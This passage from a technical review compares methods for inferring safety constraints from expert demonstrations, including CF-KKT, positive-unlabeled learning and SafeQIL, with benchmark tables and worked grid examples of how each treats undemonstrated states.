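Errors in the value network can have the same effect. The network learns only from states that the expert visited, so it extrapolates elsewhere, and step 4 favors simulations whose final states the network overrates. This kind of selection makes the constraint too strict, whereas in Q-learning it makes the agent too bold.

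The lemma also shows only that at least one step is forbidden, but the training raises the average over all 24 steps. Zhang and colleagues checked how much this matters using the true constraints of five simulated walking tasks. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the kept simulations contained a real violation. Between 75 and 100 per cent of their states were forbidden, so in the worst case about a quarter of the states that the training pushed towards "forbidden" were safe.

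### How well CF-KKT finds the boundary

Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT in four small mazes with different unsafe regions. CF-KKT learned from about 30,000 safe expert transitions, while ICSDICE also received 7,000 transitions that might include violations. They measured accuracy as the area shared by the predicted and true unsafe regions, divided by the total area the two regions cover. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. If the predicted and true regions were equal in size, CF-KKT's prediction would cover about 83 per cent of the true region and ICSDICE's about 60 per cent.

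In this comparison, the researchers counted as unsafe the 15 per cent of positions with the highest scores under each method. The result therefore shows how well each method ranks positions by danger, but not whether it puts the boundary between safe and unsafe in the right place.

They then planned routes under each learned constraint and also tested IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a policy directly, without inferring a constraint. The table gives the percentage of time steps that violated the true constraint. The planner given the true constraint still violated it slightly because its controller cut the corners of its planned routes.

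| Maze | True constraint known | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | IQ-Learn | Starts from which IQ-Learn reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8 | 17.4 | 4.2 | 12.4 | 10 of 20 |
| Wide | 3.2 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 0.1 | 5 of 20 |
| Disk | 0.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 14.3 of 20 |
| Zigzag | 6.0 | 20.9 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 7 of 20 |

In the Wide maze, IQ-Learn violated the constraint 0.1 per cent of the time, but it reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starts, compared with an average of 17.7 for CF-KKT. IQ-Learn violated the constraint more often in the other three mazes, although still less often than CF-KKT in Disk and slightly less often in Zigzag. An agent that rarely reaches the goal can still have a low violation rate, so the violation rate means little without the success rate.

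On the five walking tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent relative to ICSDICE. The largest reduction was for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, from 87.5 violations per 1,000 steps to 2.8. This task suits the method because the robot is rewarded directly for speed, so a simulation with a higher reward has usually broken the limit. The smallest reduction, from 83.0 to 54.3, was for HalfCheetah, where the constraint applied to position and the reward to speed.

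CF-KKT learned these constraints from safe data alone, but Zhang and colleagues trained the final policies on the same mixed dataset that ICSDICE uses. The walking results therefore don't show that a robot can learn the whole task without unsafe data.

The method also depends on an accurate reward function. Violations on a task that limited joint speeds rose from 15.3 to 89.4 when a learned reward replaced the known one. Training the learned reward to match the true reward's gradients as well as its values reduced violations only to 67.0.

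Their most informative test removed parts of the training objective. They counted how many transitions in the mixed dataset each learned constraint would allow:

| Task | Truly allowed | Simulations only | KKT conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
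| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With the simulations alone, the network forbade everything, because nothing in its training indicated that any state was allowed. This is even stricter than forbidding only what nobody demonstrated. On three of the tasks, the resulting policies had few or no violations because the robots made almost no progress. With the KKT conditions alone, the constraint was too permissive on four of the five tasks. Combining the two worked much better, but the constraint was still stricter than the true one on every task.

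### Unlabeled states

CF-KKT attributes a violation to a whole simulated stretch. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, try to identify which states are responsible. They use positive-unlabeled learning, a branch of machine learning for data in which some examples are labeled positive and the rest are unlabeled. The demonstrated states are positive, meaning allowed. The states that a reward-seeking policy visits are unlabeled, because some may be forbidden and others safe.

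The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It trains a policy for high reward under the current constraint and records the policy's trajectories.
2. It keeps the trajectories that earn more than the demonstration from the same start, with an allowance for an imperfect expert.
3. It measures the average distance from each state on these trajectories to the k nearest demonstrated states, and labels a state forbidden if the distance exceeds a threshold.
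4. It trains a classifier on the demonstrated states and on the forbidden states from this and earlier rounds.

On the grid, suppose the expert has given only the first demonstration, through row 2. The straight route earns more, so its three undemonstrated cells are suspects. Measured in moves, with k = 3, the average distance is about 1.67 for (3,1) and 1.33 for (2,1) and (4,1). A threshold of 1.5 labels only (3,1), the real hazard. (This leaves out an adjustment for demonstrations that run close to the boundary.)

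The algorithm reaches the correct answer here because of an assumption about distance. If the hazard were at (2,1), the expert could have given the same demonstration, and the algorithm would still choose (3,1). The assumption is more reasonable in Peng and Billard's example of a robot arm that must avoid cups on a table, because positions far from every demonstrated path are more likely to be over a cup.

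The threshold determines how close this method comes to the strict rule. Peng and Billard write that at a threshold of zero, nearly every state the demonstrations did not visit counts as forbidden. On the grid, a threshold of 1 would label all three suspects forbidden, and a threshold of 1.7 would label none. They admit that choosing the threshold can be tricky. When the states are positions in space, the threshold roughly reflects how far the demonstrations stay from the obstacle. When states mix quantities such as angles and speeds, Peng and Billard instead rescale each quantity and label a chosen percentage of the most distant states.

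Peng and Billard report that their method learns more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods in four environments. One reason they give is that some earlier methods treated everything the learner visited as evidence of a violation. As the learner improves, it visits many of the same states as the expert, so those methods can forbid demonstrated states.

*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) takes a related approach without the distance test. It trains a classifier to separate demonstrated states from unlabeled ones, then moves the cutoff by an amount the designer still has to choose, to allow for safe states among the unlabeled data.

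### Graded caution

A constraint forces a yes-or-no decision about every state, even if the evidence is weak. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) avoids this by changing the values of unfamiliar states instead. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate φ(s), the probability that a state s comes from the demonstrations.

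It replaces the task reward with log φ(s), which is about −0.7 at φ = 0.5 and −4.6 at φ = 0.01. It also caps the value of every action there at roughly the value of the demonstrated action in the closest demonstrated state. The cap works through an extra term in the loss:

( max(Q(s, a), cap) − cap )²

If the closest demonstrated state is worth 8, an estimate of 12 incurs a penalty of 16, while an estimate of 5 incurs none. Both changes apply in proportion to how unfamiliar the state seems. (As printed, the formula for finding the closest state selects the one with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar. Papadopoulos and Vouros presumably mean the reverse.)

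SafeQIL's cap resembles mildly conservative Q-learning more than CQL. CQL penalizes rare actions in recorded states, whereas the cap applies to all actions in an unfamiliar state. The cap has no effect on values already below it, although the negative rewards can lower them further. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe these differences but don't test the two algorithms against each other.

Unlike CQL, SafeQIL also collects new experience during training. The new experience can correct wrong estimates of task reward but not of safety, because the agent never observes the costs. For example, a robot that enters a forbidden area gets no signal that the area was forbidden.

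Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four Safety Gymnasium tasks, with 40 human demonstrations of each. VICRL infers a probability distribution over constraints, SAC-GAIL is an imitation method, and SAC is an ordinary algorithm with no safety measures. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Task | Human | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 |
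| Point robot, drive in circles | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 |
| Car, press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 |
| Car, push objects | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30 to 93 per cent lower than SAC's. It was also lower than SAC-GAIL's on all four tasks, but SAC-GAIL earned more reward on three of them. The human demonstrators incurred no cost and earned more reward than SafeQIL on every task except driving in circles. SafeQIL's average reward was negative on both car tasks.

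The cap may contribute little to safety. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it on the goal task, the average cost fell from 34 to 29, though results varied more between runs. Removing the negative rewards for unfamiliar states raised the cost to 45. Most of the methods generally performed worse with two, four and eight times as many demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that the human's strategy changed between recording sessions, so similar states came with conflicting actions.

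### Confidence in a constraint

SafeQIL's familiarity score measures whether a state resembles the demonstrations, not the probability that it is forbidden. Papadopoulos and Vouros summarize two methods from 2024 that instead estimate uncertainty about the constraint itself. Confidence-aware inverse constrained reinforcement learning, by Subramanian and colleagues, lets the designer set a confidence level and looks for a constraint that is, with that level of confidence, at least as strict as the true one. Xu and Liu's uncertainty-aware method separates the randomness of the environment from uncertainty due to a lack of data. More demonstrations can reduce only the latter.

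A calculation on the grid shows what a confidence level requires. After both demonstrations, the learner knows that (3,1) is forbidden, and 15 other cells remain unvisited. Suppose each was a hazard with probability q before any demonstrations, independently of the others. The trips to (5,1) give no evidence about these cells, so the probability is still q. For 95 per cent confidence, the chance that all the cells left open are safe must be at least 0.95:

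- At q = 0.1, even one open cell has only a 90 per cent chance of being safe, so the robot must forbid all 15.
- At q = 0.01, it can leave five open, because 0.99⁵ is about 0.951.
- At q = 0.003, it can leave all 15 open.

The same demonstrations and confidence level can therefore lead to the strict rule, the minimal rule or something in between, depending on q, which does not come from the demonstrations. The confidence level is still useful because it makes the designer state how much risk is acceptable, but "95 per cent confident" may mostly describe the designer's initial assumption.

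Representing uncertainty doesn't ensure caution in practice either. In Papadopoulos and Vouros's tests, VICRL was by far the safest method at driving in circles, but on the goal task it had a higher cost than SAC, which does not account for safety. Zhang and colleagues add that the two 2024 methods still need to collect data by acting, which may be unsafe while the constraint is unknown.

### What to do without evidence

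All of these methods still need a default. Suppose there is a second hazard at (3,4), and the demonstrations cover only trips to (5,1). The table shows how each method would treat (3,4).

| Method | Treatment of (3,4) | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The cost that the chosen function happens to give it | The set of candidate constraints |
| Chou and colleagues | Undecided, or similar to neighboring cells | Whether the designer assumes that hazards form smooth regions |
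| ICSDICE | The network's extrapolation, unless the mixed dataset covers the cell | Which unsafe behavior somebody recorded |
| CF-KKT | The network's extrapolation, unless a simulation goes there | The weights in the training objective |
| Peng and Billard | The classifier's extrapolation, or forbidden if a high-reward trajectory goes there | The distance threshold |
| SafeQIL | Open, but with a lower value | How unfamiliar the cell looks to the network |
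| Confidence-aware inference | Forbidden or open, depending on the required confidence | The probability assumed beforehand |

Several of these defaults are side effects of settings that engineers choose for other reasons. For example, an engineer might tune the weights of CF-KKT to improve accuracy on demonstrated states without noticing that this also changes how the network treats states far from the demonstrations.

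A default can be graded instead of a flat yes or no. Suppose the robot has seen both demonstrations and must now go to (5,5), and each of the 15 cells has a 1 per cent chance of being a hazard. The strict rule forbids the trip. The minimal rule allows any shortest route that avoids (3,1). These routes cross three to seven undemonstrated cells, so the risk of entering a hazard is about 3 to 7 per cent, depending on the route.

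A small penalty for each undemonstrated cell would lead the robot along row 2, where every cell is known to be safe, and then up column 5. This route is as short as any other, avoids (3,4), and crosses only three undemonstrated cells, including the goal. The remaining risk is about 3 per cent, or 27 per cent if each cell has a 10 per cent chance of being a hazard. A larger penalty could reduce this risk only by keeping the robot at home, because every route to (5,5) crosses at least three undemonstrated cells. If the risk is too high, somebody would have to demonstrate the trip or confirm that the cells are safe.
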